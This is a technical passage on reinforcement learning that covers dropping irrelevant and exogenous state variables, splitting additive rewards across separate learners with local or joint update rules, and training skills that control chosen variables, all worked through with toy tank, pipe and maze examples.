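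Ma and colleagues also applied the method to intensive-care records of sepsis patients, where the policy sets the doses of two treatments. The method kept 3 of 47 variables, and the resulting policy had an estimated total reward of 0.31, compared with −2.34 for a policy that used all 47. Selecting on the reward alone kept two variables and scored −0.01, so most of the gain came from dropping variables, and the later rounds of the search added less. The rewards are estimates from past records, and nobody treated patients with the new policies.

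Small mistakes in the graph can cause large errors in the list of needed variables, as with the river in the tank example. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of learning the graph for a simulated robot arm that handles blocks. One got 87.5% of the arrows right and the other 90.5%. But a backward search from the reward for picking up a block classified only 53% of the variables correctly as needed or not needed with the first graph, and 96% with the second.

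A correct short list also made the robot's policies more robust. When Wang and colleagues replaced the irrelevant variables with random noise, the policies that used the shortest lists performed about as well as before, while policies with some irrelevant variables among their inputs did worse.

### Variables the agent cannot affect

The rain and the river in the tank example are exogenous: they change over time, but nothing the agent does affects them. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, split the state into an exogenous part $u$ and the rest, $c$, with

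$$P(c',u' \mid c,u,a) = P(u' \mid u)\, P(c' \mid c,u,a)$$

If the reward is also a sum $R_{\text{exo}}(u) + R_{\text{end}}(c,u,a)$, then the optimal value splits in the same way:

$$V^*(c,u) = V_{\text{exo}}(u) + V_{\text{end}}(c,u)$$

This split is exact because no action changes the first term. The agent can therefore drop $R_{\text{exo}}$ from its reward, and any policy that is optimal for the remaining reward is optimal for the original problem.

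It helps to delete reward terms that the agent cannot influence before searching backwards. Suppose the owner of the mains-fed tank also gains 1 whenever it rains. The search would then add rain to the list of variables to track, although knowing about it cannot improve any decision. Boutilier and colleagues warn of a related problem when a designer keeps only the variables with the largest effect on reward. The agent may have no control over those variables, while the designer drops variables with smaller effects that the agent could have improved.

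Exogenous rewards also slow learning. In a mobile phone network, for example, the number of customers with poor service depends heavily on how many people are using their phones, which hides the effect of the agent's settings. Dietterich and colleagues use a bound in which the number of trials needed to estimate a policy's value is proportional to the variance of the total reward. If the exogenous part has variance 99, the rest has variance 1 and the two are uncorrelated, then deleting the exogenous part cuts the number of trials by a factor of 100. But if the two parts tend to cancel out, deleting the exogenous part can increase the variance, and so the number of trials.

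Although the river is exogenous, the agent has to track it when it feeds the tank, because $V_{\text{end}}$ then depends on it. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) shows that this kind of variable can be easy to learn about. In the paper's reservoir example, the next water level is the present level plus the inflow minus the amount released. The agent knows this formula, so it only has to learn about the inflow. It sees the same inflow whatever it does, so it needs no deliberate exploration.

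Maran and colleagues measure learning by regret, the total reward lost compared with an optimal policy. The leading term of their bound grows with the square root of the number of exogenous states. For a standard method, the leading term grows with the square root of that number times the number of controllable states and the number of actions. With 100 water levels and 10 possible releases, the new term is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the square-root dependence on the number of exogenous states. The improvement over the standard method holds only if the agent knows exactly how its actions affect the controllable part and the inflow is truly exogenous. In a reservoir with sloping sides, the water level affects the surface area and therefore the evaporation, so the net inflow depends on the agent's releases.

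*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) uses "exogenous" more narrowly, for variables that affect neither the reward nor the variables that matter to it, like birds flying over a forest trail that someone is walking along. If at most $k$ variables matter and each has $S$ values, the paper's algorithm needs a number of trials that is polynomial in $S^k$ but only logarithmic in the total number of variables, so thousands of irrelevant variables add few trials, even if they all influence one another. For the river-fed tank, however, the river and the rain would have to count among the $k$ variables that matter.

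### Ignoring variables without a reward

An agent can also learn to ignore some variables before anyone gives it a task. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between the skill an agent runs and the state it later reaches. Roughly, it measures how well an observer could identify the skill from that state. In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) call a variable control-irrelevant if the agent cannot affect it and it does not influence anything the agent can affect. They prove that at least one way of maximising empowerment uses only policies that ignore such variables. An observer cannot learn from these variables which skill the agent ran, and reacting to them does not widen the range of outcomes the agent can produce.

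The theorem assumes that the agent observes the whole state, and it does not rule out other optimal policies that react to irrelevant variables. Bastankhah and colleagues exclude these by assuming that, among policies with the same results, the agent picks the one whose actions depend least on the state. For the learned representation to ignore the noise as well, they assume that the representation keeps only what helps to identify the skill, and that the noise can eventually move from any value to any other.

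In practice these extra conditions may matter less. In a maze, a simulated walking robot and a simulated kitchen, the learned representation varied at least about a thousand times more with the control-relevant variables than with added noise, even though nothing in training explicitly encouraged it to ignore the noise. In the maze, the result also held with much larger networks.

### Irrelevant to the reward but changed by the agent

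Empowerment and the backward search leave out different variables. The backward search drops whatever does not influence the reward, including things that the agent's own actions change. The two properties are separate, and all four combinations occur:

| | The agent's actions can change it | They cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Influences the reward** | the block a robot must stack | the traffic light a car must obey |
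| **Does not influence it** | the other blocks on the table | birds above a forest trail |

The left-hand column contains the variables reached by following the arrows forwards from the action instead of backwards from the reward. Confusing the two questions causes errors in practice. Wang and colleagues tested two earlier methods that assume relevant and irrelevant variables evolve separately. That assumption fails in the stacking task because the gripper can move every loose block. One method kept almost all the variables and the other discarded almost all.

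Suppose the agent with the tank has two ways to fill it. Opening the valve fully fills the tank by the next step but bursts an old pipe. Opening it halfway fills the tank with probability 0.9 per step and leaves the pipe intact. Once full, the tank stays full, and nothing else depends on the pipe. The backward search therefore drops the pipe, so a burst pipe and an intact one are the same state in the agent's model. With a reward of 1 per step for a full tank and $\gamma = 0.9$, opening the valve fully is worth 9 and opening it halfway about 8.9. The agent opens the valve fully, bursting the pipe for a gain of about 0.1.

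*Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) describes a method that would keep the pipe, because it retains every variable the agent can change. But Wang and colleagues found that agents learned as fast or faster with their shorter lists of variables, which is a practical reason to drop such variables. Keeping the pipe in the state would not protect it anyway. By the Necessary Feature Lemma, the Q-values would be the same whether or not the pipe was intact, and the agent would still open the valve fully. To protect the pipe, the reward has to include it. In this example, a reward above about 0.011 per step for an intact pipe would make the agent open the valve halfway.

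## Can each reward term have its own learner?

Each term of an additive reward can have its own learner, as long as every learner estimates the future reward from its term under the actions the whole agent actually takes. If each learner instead estimates this reward as if it alone chose all later actions, the agent may stand still forever.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give every reward term its own learner with its own Q-function. In each state, the learners send their Q-values for all the actions to an arbiter, which picks the action with the highest sum. Take the empty tank from the previous section, with a reward of 1 per step for a full tank and 0.02 per step for an intact pipe. If the agent's policy is to open the valve halfway and $\gamma = 0.9$, the learners report these values:

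| Action now | Tank learner | Pipe learner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| open fully | 9.00 | 0.02 | 9.02 |
| open halfway | 8.90 | 0.20 | 9.10 |
| keep shut | 8.01 | 0.20 | 8.21 |

The arbiter opens the valve halfway. Russell and Zimdars consider this design better than one in which the learners only recommend actions. In that design, the tank learner would recommend opening the valve fully, the pipe learner would recommend anything else, and the arbiter would have no way to weigh the two recommendations. With the Q-values, it can calculate that opening the valve halfway instead of fully lowers the tank's value by 0.10 and raises the pipe's by 0.18.

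### Who chooses the next action?

Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $x$, receives $r_j$ from reward term $j$ and arrives in state $x'$. Learner $j$ then moves its estimate $Q_j(x,a)$ towards a target. Under the local rule, which is ordinary Q-learning applied to one term, the target assumes that this learner will also choose the next action:

$$r_j + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_j(x',a')$$

Under the joint rule, the target uses the action that the arbiter would choose:

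$$r_j + \gamma\, Q_j(x',a^*), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_k Q_k(x',a')$$

Sarsa, a standard learning algorithm, is close to the joint rule because it uses the action the agent actually takes next. Russell and Zimdars show that the agent reaches an optimal policy for the full reward if every learner runs Sarsa, but not if every learner runs Q-learning.

A small example, based on one in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017), shows how badly the local rule can fail. An agent is in a middle state. Going left ends the episode with a reward of 1 from the first term, and going right ends it with a reward of 1 from the second. Waiting leaves the state unchanged and gives no reward. Under the local rule, the first learner's value for waiting is $\gamma$, because it is calculated as if the agent will go left at the next step. The second learner's value is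 also $\gamma$, calculated as if the agent will go right.

| Action | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Sum | Sum if $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| wait | $\gamma$ | $\gamma$ | $2\gamma$ | 1.8 |

For any $\gamma$ above 0.5, the arbiter chooses to wait. The agent faces the same choice at the next step, so it waits forever and earns nothing. Breaking ties at random would not help, because waiting scores strictly higher than any other action. If the two rewards differ, the agent waits forever when $\gamma$ exceeds the larger reward divided by their total, which is 0.75 for rewards of 3 and 1.

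Russell and Zimdars's name for this mistake is the "illusion of control", as Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023) note in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*. Laroche and colleagues call the middle state an "attractor", and define an attractor as any state where

$$\max_a \sum_j Q_j(x,a) < \gamma \sum_j \max_a Q_j(x,a)$$

The left side is the most the agent can get by acting now, according to the summed estimates. The right side is the learners' combined prediction after a wasted turn, with each prediction made as if that learner then controlled the agent.

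An agent can also get stuck even if it has no "wait" action. In another of their examples, the agent stands against a wall, with a fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. A step towards one fruit is a step away from the other two. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the sum is 2.36 for moving towards any fruit and 2.43 for walking into the wall, so the agent walks into the wall indefinitely. An agent may also wander around a group of such states without ever reaching a goal.

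A low discount factor prevents this. Laroche and colleagues prove that there are no attractors if every action is predictable and reversible, no reward is negative, and $\gamma$ is at most $1/(|A|-1)$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With four actions the limit is 1/3, which is a serious drawback because a reward ten steps away then counts for less than 1/50,000 of its full value.

There are also no attractors if no action is ever worse for any learner than losing a turn. The two unconnected machines from earlier meet this condition, since rebooting machine 1 delays the repair of machine 2 by one step, as doing nothing would. When both are down, the local rule gives 17.1 for rebooting either machine, which is the correct value, and 16.2 for doing nothing, so the agent reboots one. With three machines down, the sum is too high, at 25.2 instead of 24.4, but the agent still reboots one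 of them. The local rule is therefore fairly safe when the terms only compete for the agent's time, but dangerous when progress on one term undoes or rules out progress on another.

### What the joint rule costs

The joint rule removes the trap. Start from the values in the waiting example with $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose each update sets an estimate to its target. While the arbiter chooses waiting, each update multiplies each learner's value for waiting by 0.9. The sum falls from 1.8 to 1.62, then to 1.46, and after six updates it is 0.96, so going left or right is now better. If the arbiter goes left, the values for waiting become 0.9 for the first learner and 0 for the second, which is correct for an agent that waits once and then goes left.

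Adding up the targets of the joint rule shows why it works:

$$\sum_j \left[r_j + \gamma\, Q_j(x',a^*)\right] = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \sum_j Q_j(x',a')$$

This is the target of a single Q-learner with the full reward. If every learner keeps a table over the full state and they all use the same learning rate, the sum of their estimates matches the single learner's estimate after every update. The agent finds the optimal policy, as Laroche and colleagues prove, but it learns no faster than the single learner and its total estimates are just as noisy. The obvious candidate for speeding up learning is to give each learner fewer variables.

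The joint rule makes it harder to give each learner only part of the state. Under the local rule, a learner needs only the variables that a backward search from its own reward term finds, but under the joint rule its value also depends on what the arbiter will do, and therefore on anything that affects the other terms. With the two unconnected machines, for example, a learner that observes only machine 2 cannot predict whether the administrator will repair machine 1 first. Laroche and colleagues have no proof that the joint rule converges when learners observe only part of the state.

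In their experiments it converged anyway. The test was a maze game with 75 possible fruit positions, two randomly moving ghosts, and about $10^{28}$ states. Each fruit position had its own learner, which saw only the agent's position and whether that fruit remained. With the local rule and $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the local rule was nearly optimal. The joint rule was also nearly optimal with $\gamma = 0.9$, although it had some trouble with the last fruits and took about 20 turns longer to finish. When noise was added to the rewards, the joint rule did better than the local rule with $\gamma = 0.4$, even with a hundred times the noise variance. At $\gamma = 0.4$, the value of a distant fruit is too small to distinguish from the noise.

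A designer can also keep the small local learners and correct their sum. Bouton, Julian and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a car that must avoid several pedestrians. They first computed Q-values for avoiding one pedestrian at a time, then trained a neural network to predict the difference between the combined value and the true one:

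$$Q^*(x,a) \approx Q_{\text{local}}(x,a) + \delta(x,a)$$

The corrected policy did better than both the uncorrected one and a policy that learned the whole problem from scratch. The same was true for a group of fishing boats, where selfish policies could exhaust a shared stock. The correction needs access to more of the state than the local learners have, because it must account for interactions they miss, but it starts from a useful estimate.

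### Ms. Pac-Man with 1,800 value functions

The best-known success of separate learners was on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues split the score by object and used a separate Q-function for each pellet, fruit and ghost.

Their agent evaluated random movement instead of using the local or joint rule. It learned how well moving randomly would take Ms. Pac-Man from each position to each other position, which required about 1,800 value functions. To value an object, it looked up the function for the object's current location and multiplied it by a weight for that type of object. All these functions assume the same random policy, so they add up exactly, by the linearity of value, and there are no attractors. In the waiting example with $\gamma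 = 0.9$, this method gives 0.86 for waiting and 1 for going left or right. The drawback is that the agent is too cautious. As Laroche and colleagues point out, an agent that judges its options as if it will move randomly afterward will avoid crossing a bridge, because a random walker would probably fall off.

| Player | Score, fixed start | Score, random starts |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
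| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C, given object positions | 2,423 | 589 |

A3C, a standard deep reinforcement learning method at the time, trained on 800 million frames of the game, while the new agent trained on about 150 million.

The designers gave the agent a lot of help. They wrote code to find every object on the screen, decided which variables each value function needed, added a penalty of 1,000 for touching a ghost, and tuned the weights. The agent mostly had to learn how to get around four maps. Each value function covered only about a thousand states, few enough for a table, while the whole game had about $10^{77}$. Giving A3C the object positions barely changed its score, so that part of the help does not explain the result, but A3C did not get the other parts.

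A simpler test in the same paper is more informative about decomposition itself. An agent collected five fruits on a small grid, and van Seijen and colleagues trained the same neural network with either one learning target or a separate target for each fruit location. The separate targets worked better. Performance improved further when each part of the network received input only about the agent's position and its own fruit, but the same restriction made the single-target learner worse.

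The learning target may also become simpler. Laroche and colleagues trained networks on the exact values of 1,000 states in a fruit-collecting task. When the values were known perfectly, the true objective gave by far the best policy. But among the trained networks, those that learned the summed local values, which are simpler but wrong, collected the fruit more efficiently.

### One learner for each bodily need

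In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested separate learners on a problem closer to biology. An agent moves around a grid with four resources concentrated in different places. It has four internal variables, like water or sugar levels in the body. Each falls by 0.004 per step and rises when the agent is near the matching resource. The agent must bring all four from 0.5 up to a set point of 5 and keep them there, so it cannot stay at one resource for long.

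One version of the agent had a single Q-network with a reward based on all four variables. The other had four smaller networks, each with a reward for one variable, and chose the action with the highest summed Q-value. Both versions had about 1.09 million trainable parameters and used a discount factor of 0.5, which suited the single network best. Such a low discount factor also limits the damage from the local rule that the separate networks used.

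The single network performed better when the agent started with a longer period of random actions, in tests of up to 10,000 steps. With almost no random exploration, the four networks did as well as or better than the best single network. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when the agent takes one network's preferred action, the other three gain experience that their own preferred actions would not have produced. The four-network agent also settled at its set points sooner.

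In a second test, they fixed one internal variable at 20 halfway through training. The four-network agent kept the other three variables close to their set points, while the single-network agent lost control of them and did not clearly recover. Part of the explanation may be the reward formula. If $d_i$ is the distance of variable $i$ from its set point, the agent's rewards are reductions in these quantities:

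$$D_{\text{single}} = \sqrt{d_1^4 + d_2^4 + d_3^4 + d_4^4}, \qquad D_i = d_i^2$$

The four separate rewards do not add up to the single one, so the two agents had different objectives as well as different designs. The difference is extreme in the second test, where the fixed variable is 15 away from its set point. If one other variable is 1 away and the remaining two are exactly right, correcting that variable earns its own network a reward of 1 but earns the single network only about 0.002. The test shows that rewards of small scope can be robust, but it is weaker evidence on whether to train separate learners. A fairer comparison would give the single network the sum of the four separate rewards.

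A later journal article from the same project, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports similar advantages in a wider range of environments and finds that separate learners also cope better as the number of needs grows. Animals may learn in a similar way. *Reward Bases*, a neuroscience paper, cites studies in which models that predict each kind of reward separately describe primate and rodent behaviour well.

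### Reading an agent's decisions

Separate values can be useful even when they don't speed up learning, because the designer can use them to see what the agent expects from each part of its reward. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) adds them to actor-critic methods, in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their value. The critic gets one output per reward term. Each output learns from its own term under the actor's current policy, and the actor learns from the sum of the outputs. Hu and colleagues use a critic of this kind to train skills.

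MacGlashan and colleagues built the obvious implementation on soft actor-critic, a standard method, and it performed clearly worse than soft actor-critic itself. Soft actor-critic trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to counter overestimation. If one critic predicts 5 and 1 for two reward terms and the other predicts 2 and 4, both predict a total of 6, but taking the lower value for each term gives 2 + 1 = 3. MacGlashan and colleagues instead take all the values from the critic with the lower total. They also adjust the training so that progress on one term does less harm to the others. Across eight simulated control tasks, the improved version scored slightly higher than soft actor-critic, though its results varied more.

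MacGlashan and colleagues measure each reward term's influence on a decision, which is roughly how far the chosen action would move if that term disappeared. A term can have a large value but no influence if the agent will collect it whatever it does. A term with a small value can also have a large influence. In the tank example, the pipe term contributes only 0.20 of the total value of 9.10, but without it the agent would open the valve fully. MacGlashan and colleagues use the separate values to find missing state variables and poor predictions. They also use them to spot reward terms that discourage exploration, which they then phase in gradually. If an agent flying a simulated spacecraft predicts its fuel use accurately but its crashes poorly, the designer can start by investigating the crash predictions.

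Separate Q-values can also help people other than the designer understand an agent. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked participants to work out the priorities of agents that drove on a highway or played Pac-Man. Bar charts of the separate Q-values helped them more than a selection of important moments from the agent's behaviour did. The reward weights alone would have been a poor guide to these priorities. A Pac-Man agent with no special weighting concentrated on ordinary pellets, which are worth the least individually, because the maze has so many of them.

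However, these charts can show far more reward than the agent will collect. The agents in that study learned by the local rule, so each bar shows how much an agent could earn from one reward term if it chose every later action to maximize that term alone. In the waiting example, the chart would show two bars of 0.9 for an agent that never earns anything.

The joint rule gives more accurate values, but they can still be ambiguous. In the waiting example, going left and going right are equally good. If the arbiter goes left after waiting, the two values for waiting are 0.9 and 0, and if it goes right they are 0 and 0.9. The total is the same either way, so if an agent switches between the two, the separate values change but their total doesn't. Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, go further and say that the separate values mean nothing until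 they are added up. That seems too strong for the plain joint rule, because once the policy has settled, each value is the discounted reward that its term will bring.

### Terms of very different size

Adding Q-values works only if the terms are on a sensible common scale. The first versions of the Ms. Pac-Man agent reached about 10,000 points and then got worse. As the agent learned to predict the danger from ghosts better, the value of avoiding them outweighed the value of eating the last few pellets, and it stopped finishing levels. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the combined value of everything edible to lie between 0 and 1 and reducing the weight on ghosts to match.

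Rescaling each term separately makes learning easier but does not remove the problem. Rewards in Ms. Pac-Man range from 10 to 5,000. Fatemi and Tavakoli consider splitting rewards by size so that each learner handles values between 0 and 1, then multiplying the learners' estimates by weights such as 1, 10 and 100. An error of 0.01 in the estimate weighted by 100 then changes the total by 1, as much as the largest single reward received by the learner with weight 1. Small terms are therefore the easiest to lose among the errors in larger ones, and a term that protects a minor variable is likely to be small.

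When one term should always come first, Rietz and colleagues rank the terms by priority instead of summing them. The agent learns the most important term first. It then learns the next one using only actions whose value for the first term is within a set tolerance of the best, and so on down the list. A low-priority term can then no longer outweigh the others just because its rewards are large, and a term with small rewards can still determine the choice between actions that have about the same value for the higher terms. For the empty tank, a tolerance of 0.2 on the tank's value would allow the agent to open the valve fully or halfway but not to keep it shut. The agent would then choose halfway because of the pipe's reward, even if that reward were only a millionth per step.

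## How is a skill trained to control one chosen variable?

A designer trains a skill to control one variable by computing a general-purpose reward for learning skills from that variable alone, then subtracting a penalty for changes to the other variables. The general-purpose reward involves no task, and the agent earns it for behaviour with distinct and predictable results, such as reliably ending up in different rooms.

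### Learning skills before there is a task

A skill consists of a set of states where it can start, a policy, and a stopping rule, such as a limit of 40 steps. The agent chooses a skill by its label $z$. Skill discovery means learning a useful set of skills before the agent has a task. The agent learns each skill from a skill reward $r(z,h)$, which depends on the label and on the history $h$ of states and actions while the skill runs.

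When a task arrives, the agent usually keeps its skills fixed and trains only the policy that chooses among them. The agent in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) instead pursues its task from the start and keeps revising its skills.

### Mutual information

Many skill rewards come from mutual information, which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin to choose between two skills, and each skill ends in either the left room or the right room. An observer who doesn't know the room has one bit of uncertainty about which skill ran. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning the room reduces that uncertainty:

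$$I(Z;S) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the entropy of the skill label, which is the observer's uncertainty about the label before seeing the state, and $H(Z \mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it.

| Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| always ends left | always ends right | 1 bit |
| ends left 90% of the time | ends right 90% of the time | 0.53 bits |
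| ends left half the time | ends left half the time | 0 |
| always ends left | always ends left | 0 |

As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, maximising this quantity encourages different labels to lead to distinguishable states. The quantity does not measure the size of a skill's effect. In the last row, both skills reliably take the agent to the left room, but the mutual information is zero because they do the same thing.

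The agent turns mutual information into a reward by training a discriminator, a model $d(z \mid s)$ that estimates the probability of each skill from the state. The reward is $\log d(z \mid s) - \log \nu(z)$, where $\nu(z)$ is the prior probability of choosing skill $z$. In the second row of the table, an accurate discriminator assigns probability 0.9 to the more likely skill. Ending in the usual room then gives a reward of $\log_2(0.9/0.5) = 0.85$ bits, and ending in the other room gives −2.32 bits. The average reward is 0.53 bits, which equals the mutual information.

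With a less accurate discriminator that gives probability 0.7, the average falls to 0.36. The average reward cannot exceed the true mutual information, however bad the discriminator is. The agent can therefore improve the skills and the discriminator together without the average reward overstating how distinguishable the skills are.

### Three skill rewards

Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), which Gregor and colleagues introduced, applies this idea to the state where a skill ends, given the state where it began:

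$$r_{\text{VIC}} = \log d(z \mid s_0, s_T) - \log \nu(z \mid s_0)$$

DIAYN, the method of *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), applies it to every state along the way:

$$r_{\text{DIAYN}} = \log d(z \mid s_t) - \log \nu(z)$$

A VIC agent gets one reward at the end of each skill, while a DIAYN agent gets one at every step. DIAYN also encourages each skill to act as randomly as possible. A skill that acts randomly can stay recognisable only by keeping well away from the states that other skills visit.

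Neither reward depends on distance. Two skills that end a centimetre apart earn as much as two that end in different rooms, provided the discriminator can distinguish them. This is why methods based on mutual information tend to learn simple, static skills, according to *SUSD* (Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026).

Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), by Park and colleagues, rewards distance instead. The label $z$ is a vector, and the agent learns a function $\phi$ that turns each state into a vector of the same length:

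$$r_{\text{LSD}} = \langle \phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0),\, z \rangle$$

The inner product is large when $\phi$ moves a long way in the direction of $z$. The agent could inflate this reward by scaling up $\phi$, so LSD imposes the Lipschitz constraint in its name, which requires that $\|\phi(s') - \phi(s)\| \le \|s' - s\|$ for every pair of states. On a straight line with $\phi(s) = s$, moving from 0 to 5 earns 5 under the label $z = 1$ and −5 under $z = -1$, so one skill learns to go far to the right and the other far to the left.

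*Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) notes that replacing $\|s' - s\|$ with other distance measures gives different methods. METRA, for example, measures the distance between two states by the number of steps needed to get from one to the other.

### Why skills trained on the whole state change many variables

All three rewards treat the state as a single object, so they don't depend on which variables a skill changes. Suppose a room has a door that can be open or closed and a lamp that can be on or off. An agent has four skills, and each produces a different combination. The mutual information is 2 bits, the highest possible.

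Each skill's label can be written as two binary digits. There are 24 ways to match the four labels to the four outcomes, and all of them get the full 2 bits. Only 8 of them have one digit control the door and the other control the lamp. In the other 16, changing one of the digits changes both the door and the lamp. For example, the first digit might set the door, while the lamp is on only when the two digits differ. With three binary variables, only 48 of 40,320 arrangements give each variable its own digit.

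Hu and colleagues call such skills entangled. Their example is a car in which a single skill variable affects the speed, the steering and the headlights. An agent with these skills would find it very hard to learn to switch on the headlights while keeping its speed and direction constant.

### Restricting the reward to one variable

An early attempt to train a separate policy for each variable came from Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Independently Controllable Features*. Their agent received only images, so it had to learn the variables as well. It learned several features $f_k$, each a number computed from the image, along with one policy per feature. The reward for each policy was the logarithm of its selectivity, the share of all change that falls on its own feature:

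$$\mathrm{sel}(s,a,k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|f_k(s') - f_k(s)|}{\sum_{j} |f_j(s') - f_j(s)|}\right]$$

If an action changes feature 1 by 3 and the other features by 1 in total, its selectivity for feature 1 is 0.75. In a simple test, the agent could move a small square in four directions, and the learned features matched the square's horizontal and vertical position. A network trained only to reconstruct the images reconstructed them properly but did not learn these two features. A companion paper, *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), uses the same feature–policy pairs.

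The problem is easier when the designer supplies the variables. Colaço Carr and colleagues turn an existing skill reward into one for chosen variables as follows:

1. Choose the target variables $\mathcal{V}_z$ for skill $z$.
2. Make a copy of the skill reward for each target variable.
3. Restrict each copy so that it depends only on the label, the actions and the history of its own variable.
4. Add up the copies and subtract a penalty $\ell$ for changes to the non-target variables.

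The result is

$$r_{\text{focused}}(z, h_t) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{V}_z} r_i(z, h_t^i) - \ell(h_t, \mathcal{V}_z^c)$$

where $h_t^i$ is the part of the history that concerns variable $i$, and $\mathcal{V}_z^c$ is the set of non-target variables. The first part is an additive reward in which every term has a scope of one state variable. The penalty usually has a much larger scope, because it covers all the variables that the skill should leave alone.

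For VIC, each target variable gets its own discriminator $d_i$, which estimates the skill from the first and last values of that variable:

$$r_{\text{focused-VIC}} = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{V}_z} \Big[\log d_i(z \mid s_0^i, s_T^i) - \log \nu(z \mid s_0^i)\Big] - \ell(s_0, s_T, \mathcal{V}_z^c)$$

Suppose two skills target a hammer that the agent can pick up. The discriminator receives only the hammer's status, so it cannot distinguish the skills by which rooms the agent walks to. The restricted reward is highest when one skill always picks up the hammer and the other never does. DIAYN works the same way, with a reward at every step.

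For LSD, each target variable gets its own function $\phi_i$:

$$r_{\text{focused-LSD}} = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{V}_z} \langle \phi_i(s_T^i) - \phi_i(s_0^i),\, z \rangle - \ell(s_0, s_T, \mathcal{V}_z^c)$$

Colaço Carr and colleagues print this formula with the two $\phi_i$ terms swapped, although their formula for ordinary LSD subtracts the start from the end, as above. The swap is harmless if the skills and $\phi_i$ train on the same expression, because replacing $\phi_i$ with $-\phi_i$ turns one version into the other and the Lipschitz constraint still holds. But if a programmer used opposite signs for the skills and $\phi_i$, the two would work against each other.

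### One component for each variable

Hu and colleagues use a different design in their method, DUSDi. They split the label into components, $z = (z^1, \dots, z^N)$, with one component for each state variable. Each component has $k$ settings, and a single policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ receives them all. In the car, one component would control the speed, another the steering and a third the headlights. The objective is

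$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ I(S^i; Z^i) - \lambda\, I(S^{\neg i}; Z^i) \Big]$$

where $S^{\neg i}$ stands for all the variables except $i$. The first term is large when variable $i$ reveals the setting of its own component. The second is a penalty that grows when the other variables reveal it too. Hu and colleagues set the penalty strength $\lambda$ to 0.1 in all their experiments.

The door and the lamp show what the first term does. If the lamp is on only when the two digits differ, the lamp alone gives no information about the second digit, because the first digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The first terms then add up to 1 bit, all of it from the door. If each digit controls its own variable, they add up to 2 bits. Whole-state mutual information is 2 bits in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

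In this example, the first term alone separates the components completely, because each variable has only as many values as its component has settings. If a variable has more values, other components can influence it too. Suppose the lamp has four brightness levels, two dim and two bright. Its own component could choose between the dim pair and the bright pair, while the door's component chooses the level within that pair. The first terms would still be as large as possible, but the penalty would be positive because the lamp's brightness also reveals the setting of the door's component.

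DUSDi needs two discriminators per component. One, $q_\phi^i$, estimates the setting of component $i$ from variable $i$, and the other, $q_\psi^i$, estimates it from all the other variables. The skill reward is

$$r_z = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\log q_\phi^i(z^i \mid s^i) - \lambda \log q_\psi^i(z^i \mid s^{\neg i})\Big]$$

In each training round, the agent picks a random setting for every component and runs the policy. It uses the recorded states to update the discriminators and calculate a separate reward for each component. It then updates each component's Q-function and trains the policy on their sum, as in the decomposed critics of MacGlashan and colleagues.

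With ten components, the total reward contains twenty learned terms, which makes it noisy. Hu and colleagues measured the benefit of separate Q-functions by how accurately the discriminators could identify each component's setting from its own variable. Separate Q-functions did about as well as a single one in their simplest environment and much better in two harder ones. The separate functions had more parameters, but giving the other methods larger value networks did not improve their results much.

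### Skills in sequence and components together

Colaço Carr and colleagues run skills one after another, so an agent that needs a hammer and a wrench runs the hammer skill and then the wrench skill. DUSDi keeps all the components active at once, so the agent can steer and switch on the headlights at the same time. A high-level policy picks a new setting for each component every 50 steps.

Running skills in sequence makes it easier to leave variables alone, because each skill has a definite list of non-target variables. DUSDi runs its skill components together and does not reserve any setting of a component for leaving its variable unchanged. Components that run together can make conflicting demands, like the four administrators who shared one reboot per step. But running skills in sequence does not suit tasks such as driving, where speed and steering must be controlled at the same time.

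Splitting a label into separate components can make it much easier to learn what each label does. Ten components with five settings each give $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, labels. If each label were just a number, an agent might have to try them all. If the components act independently, it can try setting 1 for every component at once, then setting 2, and so on. After five trials, it has observed the effect of every setting and can predict the effect of any combination.

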